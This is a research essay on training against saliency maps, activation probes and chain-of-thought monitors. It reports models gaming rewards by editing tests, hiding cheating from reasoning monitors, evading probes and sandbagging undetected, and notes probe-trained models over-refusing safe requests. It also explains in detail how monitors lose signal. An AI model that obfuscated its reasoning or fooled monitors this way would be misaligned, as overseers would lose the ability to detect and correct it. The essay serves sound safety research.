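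Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, keep the gradient penalty but apply it to the largest gradient with respect to the irrelevant features in a neighbourhood of each training example. If that gradient never exceeds δ within a distance ε, no change of size ε to the irrelevant features can move the output by more than δ·ε. The penalty therefore limits how the network behaves, not only what the saliency map shows. It would penalize the function 3x² − 2x³ from the previous section, whose slope reaches 1.5 halfway between the two values in the data. Nobody can compute the exact maximum for a large network, so Ghitu and colleagues approximate it by random sampling, a search or an upper bound. They report about 20% fewer errors than the best earlier methods, with annotations on as little as a fifth of the training examples.

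### Tests from 2025 and 2026

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) make the clearest recent comparison. They pasted pictures of clothing onto photographs and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a particular kind of background, or a tint over the whole image. The shortcut matched the label in up to 95% of the training images and was random in the main test.

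Two penalties on the input gradient moved, on average, up to 14 percentage points more of the map's importance onto the clothing, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Training on extra images with everything but the clothing masked out raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points. Dembinsky and colleagues also tested the networks on images that showed only the clothing or only the shortcut, and found that masking made the networks rely more on the clothing. Masking helped least with the tint, which remains on the clothing when the background is masked. The team chose λ for each method by its accuracy on the same test with random shortcuts, so all of these gains are probably somewhat overstated.

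*Where Not to Learn* (2026) reports a more favourable result for a penalty that uses object masks. Task performance rose, and attributions improved even under methods not used in training. The paper cautions that such agreement does not establish causal grounding or robustness to new data. This caution is right, because attributions for the networks of Dimanov and colleagues also improved under six explanation methods, though the networks probably kept some of their reliance on the forbidden feature.

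*From Attribution to Action* (2025) reports that good annotation masks help a network generalize and poor ones make its predictions worse. *Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?* (2025) examined related penalties meant to make a model ignore a known shortcut, and found that the model can still exploit information about the shortcut, especially when it correlates with other inputs or with the answer.

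### Dropping a feature or hiding it

Ross and colleagues' success seems to conflict with the 2019 manipulation experiments, in which a similar kind of penalty appears to have changed only the maps. Heo, Joo and Moon told a NeurIPS reviewer that the outcome depends on the training objective and the model's capacity. They also mention in their paper a connection between the degree of fooling and the model's complexity.

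A network trained with an attribution penalty can drop the penalized feature, which raises the task loss by however much the feature was worth. It can also keep using the feature but hide it from the attribution method, which may require larger weights or make predictions less accurate. If training finds the better of these two options, the network should drop features that it can easily replace and hide those that it cannot.

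Several results fit this explanation. In the 5-by-5 images, the top row predicted the label as well as the corners did, so ignoring the corners did not reduce accuracy. In the decoy digits, the digit alone was enough for 96% accuracy. By contrast, a photograph of an elephant contains no substitute for the elephant, and the networks in the manipulation experiments kept using the object. The sentiment task of Pruthi and colleagues comes close to isolating the difficulty of hiding, because every network needed the film reviews, but BERT could hide its use of them and the simplest network could not.

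But the task loss alone can't explain why any network drops a feature. Let f be the difference between the logits, x_j the penalized feature and x⁽ⁱ⁾ the training examples, and consider

g(x) = f(x) − Σ_i φ(‖x − x⁽ⁱ⁾‖/r) · (x_j − x_j⁽ⁱ⁾) · ∂f/∂x_j(x⁽ⁱ⁾)

where φ is a smooth bump that equals 1 near zero and falls to 0 by the time its argument reaches 1. If r is small enough that the bumps do not overlap, g agrees with f at every training example and has zero slope in x_j there. Elsewhere it differs from f by at most r times the largest slope. The gradient penalty is therefore zero, the training loss is unchanged, and the network uses the feature almost exactly as before. In a network that could represent any function, hiding would be free and dropping could at best tie with it.

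Hiding is hard because it requires sharp bends in g, whose second derivative grows like 1/r. Weight decay discourages such bends, and a network with few units cannot make many of them. The experiment with points on the plane supports this explanation better than any of the larger experiments, because Heo, Piratla and colleagues changed only the weight decay, and the network's curved boundary was replaced by one that did not depend on the vertical coordinate. PGD-Ex and the neighbourhood penalty of Ghitu and colleagues also make hiding harder, without smoothing the network's response to the useful features.

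The comparison does not explain every result. When Ross and colleagues penalized both rules in the 5-by-5 images, the network had no other way to classify them, yet it did not find a way to hide its use of either rule. Training changes the weights in small steps from their current values, so it may never reach a low-loss solution even if one exists. On the X-rays, a network could detect enlarged hearts well without the shortcut (an AUC of 0.93), so dropping it should have sacrificed little accuracy, but GradMask recovered little. The network probably found the same shortcut in pixels that the mask did not cover, rather than dropping or hiding it.

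The lender's network also has this third option. In an experiment on predicting whether defendants will reoffend, Rieger and colleagues removed race from the data, and accuracy did not fall because other columns carried much of the same information. The network still recommended jail for 44% of the black defendants who did not reoffend and 23% of the white ones. With race included, the rates were 47% and 22%. A penalty on race might therefore well produce a real change in the network and leave its decisions almost as unequal. Rieger and colleagues lowered the two rates to 39% and 20% by instead rewarding importance on race and its interactions with other features.

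None of these experiments was designed to compare how hard it is for a network to stop using a feature with how hard it is to hide that use from the saliency map. One could make this comparison with the decoy digits by keeping the network and the penalty fixed and blurring the digits a little more in each run, which would make them harder to classify without the grey square. If the network does whichever is easier, then beyond some degree of blur, changing the shade of the square should start to change the prediction even though the map still doesn't highlight the square.

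## Training against activation probes

A developer who changes a saliency map computed from a model's probabilities must also change some of those probabilities, if only slightly or on inputs outside the data. But a developer can change an activation probe's score without changing any of the model's probabilities. A probe is usually linear, meaning that it multiplies each number the model computes at some layer by a weight and adds up the results. Its score therefore depends on how the model computes its output, and a model can compute the same output in many ways.

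### The same output from different activations

Suppose a language model has the activations (3, 1) while it writes a false answer, and a deception probe reads the first number. The next layer computes 2 × 3 + 5 × 1 = 11. Swapping the two activations, along with the weights that the next layer applies to them, changes the activations to (1, 3), and the next layer computes 5 × 1 + 2 × 3 = 11. The probe's reading has fallen from 3 to 1, but the output is the same. It is also the same for every other input, so nobody could detect the swap by comparing outputs. Input gradients would not reveal it either, because they are identical for models that compute the same function, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call implementation invariance. But if the developer retrains the probe on labelled examples from the altered model, the new probe learns to read the second number, and the false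 answer scores 3 again.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, study the general case in networks with two linear layers. If the layers have weights W₁ and W₂, replacing them with QW₁ and W₂Q⁻¹, where Q is any invertible matrix, changes the activations from h to Qh, and the second layer undoes the change. This leaves so much freedom that Braun and colleagues could choose weights for which the activations for a set of items formed the shape of an elephant, while the network still solved its task as well as possible.

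A linear probe can always be adapted to such a change. If the old probe computes wh, a new probe with weights wQ⁻¹ computes wQ⁻¹Qh = wh. Deep networks are not linear, so most choices of Q would change what they compute, though reordering the units of a layer would not. They can also store information in a form that a linear probe cannot read, as Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) observed in a vision model in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*.

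Braun and colleagues also found that this freedom is limited when a network must tolerate small random errors in its weights. Its activations must then represent the structure of the task. This requirement rules out the elephant but not the swap, because it fixes the activations only up to a rotation or reflection, and swapping two numbers is a reflection.

The activations can therefore change while the behaviour stays the same. But according to *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, two models that behave differently must have different activations at some layer, unless the whole difference lies in the final layer. Ordinary training does not particularly favour changing the activations without changing the behaviour, but it does when a developer adds the probe's score to the training objective.

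### Loss and reward

The developer can do this in two ways. She can add the score to the loss and differentiate through the probe, just as attribution penalties required differentiating through the saliency map. Or she can use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers, each answer receives a reward, and training makes the answers with higher rewards more likely. She then subtracts the probe's score from the reward and doesn't need to differentiate through the probe.

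To see what each method pushes on, let π(y) be the probability that the model writes the text y, and let s(y) be the probe's score for that text. The average score is Σ π(y)s(y), and by the product rule its gradient with respect to the model's weights is

Σ_y s(y)·∇π(y) + Σ_y π(y)·∇s(y)

Fel and colleagues derive this formula for text that a model produces one token at a time. The first sum changes which texts the model writes, and the second changes the score of a given text. Reinforcement learning uses only the first sum if the developer treats the score as a fixed number. Differentiating through the probe adds the second. If the training texts are fixed in advance, only the second sum of the penalty remains.

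Suppose the model invents a date in half of its answers and admits that it doesn't know in the other half, and the probe scores the invented dates 3 and the admissions 1. The average is 2. If the model learns to invent a date only one time in ten, the average falls to 1.2. If it still invents dates half the time but a change like the swap lowers their score to 1, the average falls to 1. The loss method can produce this second result directly, but the reward method has no term that specifically trains for it.

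The reward method still exerts optimization pressure, because training favours texts that the probe scores low, whether they are honest answers or answers that the probe misjudges. If the probe reads the activations of the model being trained, its readings can drift as the weights change, even though no gradient passes through it. A developer can prevent this drift by feeding the texts to a frozen copy of the original model and running the probe on that copy. Each text's score then stays fixed, but the model can still learn to write texts that the probe misjudges.

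*Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) cites several studies showing that language models can evade activation monitors in some settings. It also examines whether the outcome depends on the training method.

### Toxicity

Wehner and Fritz had Gemma-3-1B, a small language model without alignment training, reply to toxic comments from online discussions. A separate text classifier labelled the replies as toxic or harmless. Each probe learned from 500 examples to predict these labels from the model's layer 20 activations, averaged over each reply.

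The first experiment used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. The original model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 comments. The reply with the lowest probe score became the preferred answer, and the one with the highest score became the rejected answer. The probe was used only to select these pairs, so no gradient passed through it. For comparison, another model was trained on pairs chosen by the text classifier.

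The second experiment used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given texts, here the toxic comments. The loss included the probe's predicted probability of toxicity, and the gradient passed through the probe into the model. This method is meant for developers who want a model to learn from unfiltered text without becoming toxic. But because the comments were fixed, the model could lower the penalty only by changing its activations for them. The two experiments nearly isolate the two sums in the formula.

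The table gives the share of toxic replies to 100 new comments and the AUC of three kinds of probe. AUC measures how well a probe ranks toxic examples above harmless ones. Held-out probes were trained on the original model but were not used in its later training. Retrained probes were fitted to the model's activations after that training. Before it, 22% to 23% of replies were toxic.

| Training | Toxic replies | Probes used in training | Held-out probes | Retrained probes |
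|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Fine-tuning, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning, one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Fine-tuning, ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

DPO made the model less toxic, and the probes used in training still worked. With fine-tuning, the penalty changed the share of toxic replies by only three percentage points. A heavier penalty did not clearly help. In trials with ten probes and penalty weights from 1 to 1,000, between 32% and 42% of replies were toxic, compared with 40% without a penalty. When training used a single probe, that probe became slightly less accurate, and retraining it brought its AUC back to 0.973.

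This is consistent with the first sum changing behaviour and the second changing activations, but the evidence is weak. Wehner and Fritz ran each experiment once and describe the results as noisy. The experiments also differ in more than the route, since fine-tuning trained the model to write toxic comments and DPO did not.

Strangely, the probes did worst on the model trained with the text classifier, although no probe was used in its training. Wehner and Fritz suggest that DPO with a probe favors preserving the features the probe reads, because the model must distinguish preferred replies from rejected ones. I doubt this explains the difference, since a model trained on the classifier's pairs must also distinguish toxic replies from harmless ones. That model wrote the fewest toxic replies, so there may have been fewer examples for fitting and testing new probes. Whatever the cause, a probe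 can lose accuracy even when no one has trained against it, so a study that reports such a loss needs a comparison model trained without the probe.

A probe can also fail without any change in its AUC. Suppose toxic replies score 0.9 and harmless ones 0.4, and an alarm sounds above 0.5. If training lowers the scores to 0.4 and 0.1, the AUC is still perfect but the alarm never sounds. Wehner and Fritz believe that something like this happened in fine-tuning, where scores fell but mostly kept their order. They also believe that resetting the threshold would restore much of the accuracy, but someone would first have to notice that it needed resetting.

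### Hallucinations

Goodfire, an interpretability company, used probe scores as rewards to train a larger model, Gemma-3-12B-IT, to correct its own hallucinations (false claims that it presents as fact). The work is described in *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), and all the results here are the company's own.

One probe finds the factual claims in an answer, and another estimates whether each claim is false. When the second probe flags a claim, the model has to maintain, retract or correct it. Two more probes grade the retractions and corrections. The reward is their scores multiplied by ratings for legibility and relevance. Prasad and colleagues ran the grading probes on a frozen copy of the original model, so no gradient could reach the activations through them.

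They report 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model produced. The trained model's unaided answers contained only 10% fewer. Inserting corrections while the model was still writing made later errors less common, which accounted for another 35 percentage points, and the corrections themselves accounted for 13. The full figure also depends on sampling 32 candidate corrections and using the probes to choose among them. With the same monitoring and inserted corrections, the original model produced roughly 31% fewer hallucinations without any training.

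The 10% improvement in first drafts is still interesting because it was a side effect of a reward that applied only to corrections. The model made 63.4 factual claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so it did not improve by saying less. A weakness is that an outside model, Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search, both supplied the labels for the probes and judged the final answers. If it made systematic mistakes, the probes could have learned them and the evaluation would have missed them. Prasad and colleagues did check labels by hand.

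The method is attractive because it is cheap. Grading the first 300 training steps with Gemini would have cost an estimated $344,000, whereas the probes cost about $3,800.

Prasad and colleagues then tested whether the grading probes still worked on the trained model. They had the probes choose among 32 candidate corrections, once using the original model's activations and once using the trained model's. The shares of successful corrections and retractions were essentially the same in both cases. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a post on the company's website, concludes from this that changing behaviour is "far easier than changing representations", though it calls the result "only a first data point".

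The conclusion goes too far. Since the probes ran on a frozen copy, changing the trained model's activations could not have lowered the score of any text, so training put no pressure on them to change. The test shows that the activations did not drift enough to upset the probes' ranking of corrections in the single run that Prasad and colleagues tested. It provides little evidence of how activations would respond to such pressure. It also could not reveal corrections that fool the probes in both models. However, the success rates that Gemini measured rose during training, which suggests that the corrections really improved. Prasad and colleagues are more cautious in the paper and say that further optimization might change the result.

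### The two routes on the same task

Fel and colleagues, also at Goodfire, made the comparison the earlier study lacked. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on number puzzles and told it not to open a file containing the target number. Opening the file was an easy way to earn a high reward. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model opened it in about 15% of attempts at first and in every attempt within ten updates.

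They then subtracted a probe's score from the reward. In one version the gradient passed through the probe, in another it did not, and in a third a separate frozen model read the texts. All three versions nearly eliminated the forbidden behaviour, and the model solved 96% to 98% of the puzzles honestly. To test the original probe, they fed the same earlier transcripts to each trained model, so any change in the probe's readings had to come from the activations. The probe's accuracy fell from 98% to 57% when the gradient had passed through it, where guessing would give 50%, and stayed between 87% and 90% in the other versions. Newly fitted linear probes reached 97% to 98% accuracy in every case.

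These averages over three runs support separating the two routes much better than the toxicity results do. They also show that a signal can be damaged without obfuscation. The model had stopped opening the file, so the ruined probe hid nothing at the time, though it would have been of little use if the behaviour had returned.

In an independent study, *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, Libon and colleagues (2026) tried to make language models less willing to answer harmful requests, applying the probe penalty only through the training loss. With frozen probes, the penalty fell to zero, but the models' harmfulness score stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. Repeatedly updating the probes during training did reduce harmful answers. They also fitted new linear probes to the models trained with updated probes. For harmfulness, these new probes had an AUC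 of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before training. For dishonesty, in a separate experiment, the AUC was 0.98 to 0.99 after training and 0.99 before.

Fel and colleagues repeated the harmfulness experiment with both routes. When the gradient passed through the probe, the original probe's AUC fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates. When the same probe supplied only a reward, its AUC stayed between 0.84 and 0.86. Newly trained probes again recovered most of the lost AUC. They ran each setting only once, but the results agree with the puzzle results, and the retraining result agrees with that of Libon and colleagues.

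Retraining a probe requires labels that do not come from the old one. Wehner and Fritz chose toxicity partly because a text classifier can easily provide such labels. A developer may want a deception probe because deceptive answers look like honest ones, but that resemblance may also leave few reliable labels for retraining it. A successful new probe shows only that the activations contain the information. Wehner and Fritz could not tell whether DPO had removed the toxic reasoning from their model or had only stopped it from reaching the replies.

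Keeping the gradient out of the probe has its own drawbacks. With a reward from a frozen copy, Fel and colleagues' models refused 14% to 20% of safe requests, compared with 2% to 10% when the gradient passed through the probe. After further training, their answers turned into long moralizing passages or repeated refusals, which the probe scored as harmless.

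## Training against chain-of-thought monitors

When Fel and colleagues used a probe's score only as a reward, training changed what the model wrote but mostly did not change the activations that the probe read. A chain of thought is itself text that the model writes, so a reward that depends on it puts direct training pressure on what the monitor reads, even if no gradient passes through the monitor.

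In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) prompted GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model, to look for signs of cheating. They measured how well this monitor worked before training against it, then added its verdict to the reward.

### The monitor before any pressure

Baker and colleagues first watched a reasoning model from the same family as OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini during its training. The model had to add functions to a codebase so that automatic tests would pass. It found two shortcuts that worked on almost every task. It could end the program before all the tests had run or cause the tests to be skipped. Because both shortcuts earned a high reward, the model quickly came to use them more often.

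The shortcuts leave recognisable strings in the code, so the researchers could find them with a text search and count how many the monitor had flagged. They compared a monitor that saw only the model's actions and final outputs with one that also saw its chain of thought. In the table, recall is the share of shortcuts that the monitor flagged, and precision is the share of its flags that marked one of the two shortcuts.

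| Monitor sees | Recall, early exit | Recall, skipped tests | Recall, both | Precision, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| Actions and chain of thought | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |

The precision figures are probably too low, because the monitors were looking for any kind of cheating and the text search covered only two kinds. GPT-4o missed 40% of the shortcuts without the model's reasoning and 5% with it, although it was a much weaker programmer than the model it was monitoring. The reasoning helped because the model often wrote its plan there in plain English.

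The monitor flagged the skipped tests before staff noticed them, and also caught rarer tricks that worked on a single task. Nobody knows how many of these it missed, because there was no text search to check it against.

### Adding the verdict to the reward

For the training experiment, Baker and colleagues used a less advanced reasoning model and similar coding tasks. Each task began with some tests failing, and the model earned its reward by making every test pass. The model could edit the tests but was told not to. The researchers counted an attempt as cheating if the final code passed all the tests as the model left them but failed at least one of the original tests.

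This definition does not depend on the reasoning or the monitor, so it provides a held-out check that most of the saliency experiments lacked. It excludes other ways of cheating, such as writing the expected answers into the program, so the true rate of cheating may be higher.

A baseline model received a reward for passing the tests, while a second model also had to avoid being flagged by the monitor. In this experiment the monitor read only the chain of thought, so any change in the monitor's performance had to come from the reasoning.

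The baseline model cheated more as training went on. By the halfway point the monitor caught almost every case, because the model's reasoning had become quite open about the cheating. The penalized model cheated less than the baseline and solved more tasks honestly. But it still cheated at what Baker and colleagues call a significant rate, which they plot without giving a figure. The penalty had taught the model to hide this remaining cheating, and the monitor's recall fell to nearly zero.

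Penalizing plans to cheat in a model's reasoning can reduce cheating while leaving the monitor unable to catch what remains, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model's reasoning contains a plan to cheat in 80 of 100 attempts. It cheats in all 80 and in one of the other 20, so the monitor catches 80 of 81 cases. Training then penalizes the plans until they disappear. If the model still cheated in only one of every 20 attempts with harmless-looking reasoning, it would now cheat in 5 of 100. But cheating still makes the tests pass, and attempts that cheat after harmless-looking reasoning earn the full reward, so training makes them more common. If they reach 40 in 100, cheating has fallen by about half, but the monitor catches none of it.

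The reward in this example does not compare the reasoning with the action, so it cannot penalize a mismatch between them. The attribution penalties had a similar limitation because they were computed from the saliency map and did not include how much the network relied on the feature.

### Filtering instead of training

A developer can also use the monitor as a filter, discarding any attempt it flags and having the model retry. Baker and colleagues simulated this with up to 32 tries per task. Early in training, the penalized model produced more honest solutions than the baseline, and no more of its cheating got past the filter than the baseline's. About a quarter of the way through training, undetected cheating began to climb quickly for the penalized model but stayed low for the baseline.

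This is because filtering depends more on an informative signal than on a well-behaved model. Suppose the baseline cheats in 90 of 100 attempts, and the monitor catches 99% of these and accepts every honest one. About 11 attempts are accepted, and 8% of them are cheating. If the penalized model cheats in only 40 of 100 attempts but the monitor catches none, 40% of the accepted attempts are cheating. Filtering the baseline takes about nine attempts for each accepted answer. In the experiment it took even more, and by the middle of training the baseline often had no acceptable attempt among its 32.

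In most real tasks, developers would struggle to tell when to stop training against the monitor. Baker and colleagues could locate the turning point at the quarter mark only because they had built an environment where they could measure cheating without the monitor. Developers usually have the monitor as their main evidence of cheating, and it flags less cheating after the turning point than before.

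The near-total loss of recall depends on the monitor seeing only the reasoning. Editing a test is a crude trick, and a monitor that also read the code changes would probably have caught much of it. Still, the monitor that saw only actions had missed 40% of the earlier shortcuts, which were also crude.

### Text that does part of the work

A network does not use its saliency map, which is computed after the prediction, so a false map reduces accuracy only if the weight changes that produced it also do. A chain of thought is different because each token a model writes becomes part of the input for the next. To solve 32u + 4 = 3044, a model can write down 3040 and then only has to divide by 32. If it leaves out the 3040, it has to do both the subtraction and the division internally. Suppressing the text may therefore make the model less capable.

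In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) measured this loss of accuracy on equations of that kind. They rewarded a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, for answering correctly while a monitor that read its reasoning predicted a wrong answer. When rewarded only for correct answers, the model solved nearly every equation in about 150 tokens. When the monitor also had to predict wrongly, it rejected nearly all of the reasoning, the responses shrank to about 100 tokens, and accuracy fell to about 60%. The model had left out steps it could not reliably do without writing them down.

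The 7-billion-parameter version of the same model misled the monitor almost completely without this loss of capability. When the researchers warned the monitor to expect missing steps, training the model to evade it took much longer but still worked in 90% of cases. Pruthi and colleagues had seen a similar difference between BERT and their simplest network. The loss of capability protects a monitor only while the model needs its written reasoning, and larger models can do more without it.

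The protection also depends on how much reasoning the misbehaviour requires. Changing a test so that it always passes takes very little. Baker and colleagues expect more complex cheating to be harder without explicit reasoning, though they also expect models to get better at cheating without it.

Baker and colleagues argue that the useful property of a chain of thought is monitorability rather than faithfulness. A chain of thought is monitorable if it contains enough information, in a form the monitor can understand, to predict the behaviour in question. It might omit most of what led to an answer and still reveal a plan to cheat.

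### Obfuscation under the task reward alone

In their main experiments, Anwar and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen models in three environments, each with a flaw in its reward:

- In short Python problems, the model had to pass two tests that it could see. A third, hidden test showed whether it had written a general solution or one that worked only for those two.
- In hard mathematics problems, the grader accepted any negative number as well as the right answer.
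- In translating mathematical statements into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, the model needed only to produce something that compiled. A trivial statement unrelated to the original would do.

The monitor was another Qwen model that read the prompt and the chain of thought. Adding its verdict to the reward lowered the monitor's accuracy in all three environments. On the Python problems, the trained model cheated less for roughly the first 400 of 1,500 steps, then went back to cheating in ways the monitor no longer detected. Baker and colleagues' experiment showed the same pattern of early improvement followed by obfuscation in a much larger model.

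In a new finding, the monitor's accuracy also dropped sharply on the mathematics and Lean tasks when the reward contained no monitor. The reasoning read like a genuine attempt, with correct intermediate steps, but the final output exploited the flaw. Anwar and colleagues conclude that obfuscation does not require any pressure on the chain of thought.

This is plausible and does not require anything like concealment. Writing a negative number takes no planning, so training does not push the model to write out a plan. However, the problem is more likely in these experiments than in ordinary training, because the system prompt for the mathematics task included a hint about the trick.

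Monitor accuracy is also a poor measure of how the reasoning changed, because it depends on how often the model cheats. If the share of cheating answers rises from 10% to 90%, the accuracy of a monitor that never flags anything falls from 90% to 10%, even if the reasoning stays the same. The completions the researchers inspected are better evidence, as is a measured drop in how much the reasoning revealed about the output.

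They express this last quantity as mutual information, which is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let X be the prompt, Z the chain of thought, O the output and Y the property the monitor looks for, such as whether the output cheats. Let δ be the accuracy that the best possible monitor gains from reading Z in addition to X. Then

0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2·I(Y; Z | X))

so if the reasoning carries no information about cheating, no monitor can gain anything from it. They also show that

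I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | X, Y)

The left side measures how closely the reasoning and the output are related. It can be large even if the first term on the right is zero, for example if the reasoning determines how the code will be organised but doesn't indicate whether the model will cheat. A chain of thought that the model needs may therefore be useless to a monitor. Real monitors also perform worse than the best possible one, because they misinterpret the reasoning or misjudge the output it leads to.

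### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

The remedy that Anwar and colleagues propose is to add an estimate of I(O; Z | X) to the reward. During training, the model makes 16 attempts at each prompt. For attempt i, with reasoning z_i and output o_i, the estimate is

Î_i = log π(o_i | z_i, x) − log[(1/16) Σ_k π(o_i | z_k, x)]

where π is the model's own probability. Suppose an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.05 after the reasoning from each of the other 15 attempts. The average over all 16 is 0.097, and the estimate is log(0.8/0.097), or about 2.1. If the output were equally likely after all 16, the estimate would be zero. Nobody has to label any attempt as honest or dishonest.

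With this term added, the monitor stayed accurate in all three environments even though its verdict was still part of the reward. Cheating disappeared during training on the Python problems, never became established in mathematics, and became less common in Lean. One reason may be that the easiest tricks are repetitive. A model that answers −1 every time cannot earn the extra reward, because the reasoning from the other attempts predicts −1 just as well.

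The same experiments show that a plausible chain of thought can be misleading. A separate language model graded the reasoning from 0 to 4 for coverage, or how completely it accounted for the final answer. On the mathematics problems, coverage was 2.13 with the task reward alone, 3.27 with the monitor's verdict added and 3.33 with the remedy as well. Without the remedy, training against the monitor produced reasoning that looked nearly as complete as it did with the remedy, but was unreliable for monitoring.

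The remedy has a weakness. Because the estimate uses the model's own probabilities, reasoning in a private code would score well as long as the model could use it. In the equation task, where the monitor's reward directly opposed clear reasoning, one of five runs with the remedy ended up not misleading the monitor, and three misled it part of the time. The fifth produced text the monitor could not interpret, but failed at the equations.

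The extra reward also gives the model one more thing to optimize. Anwar and colleagues trained a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, on science questions and told it that the grader rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable. The share of responses that repeated the answer at least twice in the reasoning rose from 3.8% to 55.1%. They say this did not meaningfully change the estimated mutual information, but their figures show a 26% rise. The rate of openly stated attempts to exploit the grader stayed at about 1%.

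### Ordinary reinforcement learning at larger scale

If a task reward alone can produce obfuscation, large training runs at AI labs might already be making chains of thought harder to monitor. Guan, Wang and colleagues, also at OpenAI, looked for this effect in *Monitoring Monitorability*, using a measure that, unlike accuracy, doesn't depend on how common the behaviour is. They multiply the share of cases of the behaviour that the monitor catches by the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72. One that never flags anything scores 0, and one that guesses at random scores 0.25.

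They applied this to 13 evaluations of three kinds. Some change the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor judges whether the change influenced the answer. Others use problems with only a few known solutions, and the monitor judges whether the reasoning shows one of them. The rest use tasks whose outcome reveals what the model did, such as impossible coding problems whose tests pass anyway.

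Guan and colleagues tracked monitorability scores over two training runs, for early versions of o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. In both, the average rose at the start and then stayed fairly level, apart from a noticeable dip in the middle of the Codex run. The scores mostly rose and fell with the length of the reasoning. Scores on three of the simpler evaluations fell during the o3 run, and the researchers attribute two of these declines to shorter reasoning. They conclude that reinforcement learning did not meaningfully reduce monitorability in these runs, but stress that they tracked only two.

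This is compatible with the findings of Anwar and colleagues, because an average over 13 broad evaluations can hold steady even if the signal fails for one trick that a particular reward favours. Guan and colleagues did find individual failures of this sort, mainly in tasks that the model could not complete, where it could misbehave just by claiming success.

They also trained models about the size of o4-mini to be harder to monitor, to see whether the evaluations would detect it. Rewarding reasoning that made later actions hard to predict greatly lowered the scores, at first mostly by making the reasoning much shorter. In another run, they penalized any mention of three topics, including reward hacking. This caused only a small drop in one of the 13 evaluations, probably because the topics rarely came up in training. Narrow pressure can therefore leave the overall score almost unchanged,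 so the score is less reassuring when a laboratory has applied such pressure by mistake.

### Reasoning graded by mistake

According to Guan and colleagues, OpenAI and other developers do not directly reward the style or content of the chain of thought during reinforcement learning, but training can still shape it indirectly. Limits on length encourage compressed reasoning, and training on the final answers can affect the reasoning because the same weights produce both.

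Even fixing the flaws that a monitor exposes can create some training pressure against the monitor, because the tricks it doesn't flag can still earn rewards. Baker and colleagues made such fixes and had seen no evidence that this mattered. They suggest that developers who want to show users clean reasoning have another model summarize the original and leave the original alone.

In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally let some of the language models that graded its models' work during training see the chains of thought. Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation that saw a draft of the disclosure before publication, examines it in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* (2026). The affected grader had scored 1.5% of the attempts in training GPT-5.4 Thinking. According to the review, Anthropic made a similar mistake with Claude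 Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, exposing the reasoning in 8% of training episodes.

OpenAI used a new system that scans training runs for graded reasoning to find the problem, and then looked for damage. It found no measurable difference in rewards between graders that could see the reasoning and graders that could not. The monitorability score from Guan and colleagues' evaluations stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and saw no effect on the score, but it did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking. In separate experiments, deliberately grading the reasoning did not substantially change several of its properties, and all but one of those experiments used more graded samples than any released model had received.

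Redwood Research's reviewer wrote that this evidence removed about 80% of the added concern about deploying the models. The remaining worry is about rare statements. Suppose a model mentioned a desire for power in 0.1% of the graded attempts and lost some reward each time. The model could learn to stop mentioning that desire while otherwise reasoning normally, and neither the comparison of graders nor the monitorability score would show the change. The reviewer put the probability of suppression of this general kind at perhaps 3%.

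In that scenario, the penalty would affect 1.5 in every 100,000 attempts (the review gives 1.5 in 10,000, an arithmetic error). Whether such a small fraction could matter depends on how much reinforcement learning the model received, which OpenAI treats as commercially sensitive. The reviewer thinks the amount may be so large that even a tiny share of it exceeds the total used in most research on the subject. The corrected figure weakens this argument somewhat but does not refute it.

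### A decline in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI now reports monitorability results for its reasoning models and has published part of the evaluation suite. In September 2026, the results declined markedly. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's chain of thought is less likely to contain incriminating information, and the model is better at controlling what its reasoning contains when asked to.

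When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI saw no sign of hidden messages in the reasoning and suggests the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. According to system card passages quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the decline also appeared in the standard evaluations, in which nobody encouraged the model to evade anything.

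No published evidence establishes the cause. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes concern about looped Transformers, which run their input through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before writing each token. But the experts it cites worried mainly about where the technique might lead, and did not claim that it had necessarily made Astra harder to monitor. Redwood Research had earlier pointed out that pressure on final answers and training on the outputs of earlier models could also make reasoning less informative. Astra is therefore not proof that someone graded its reasoning.

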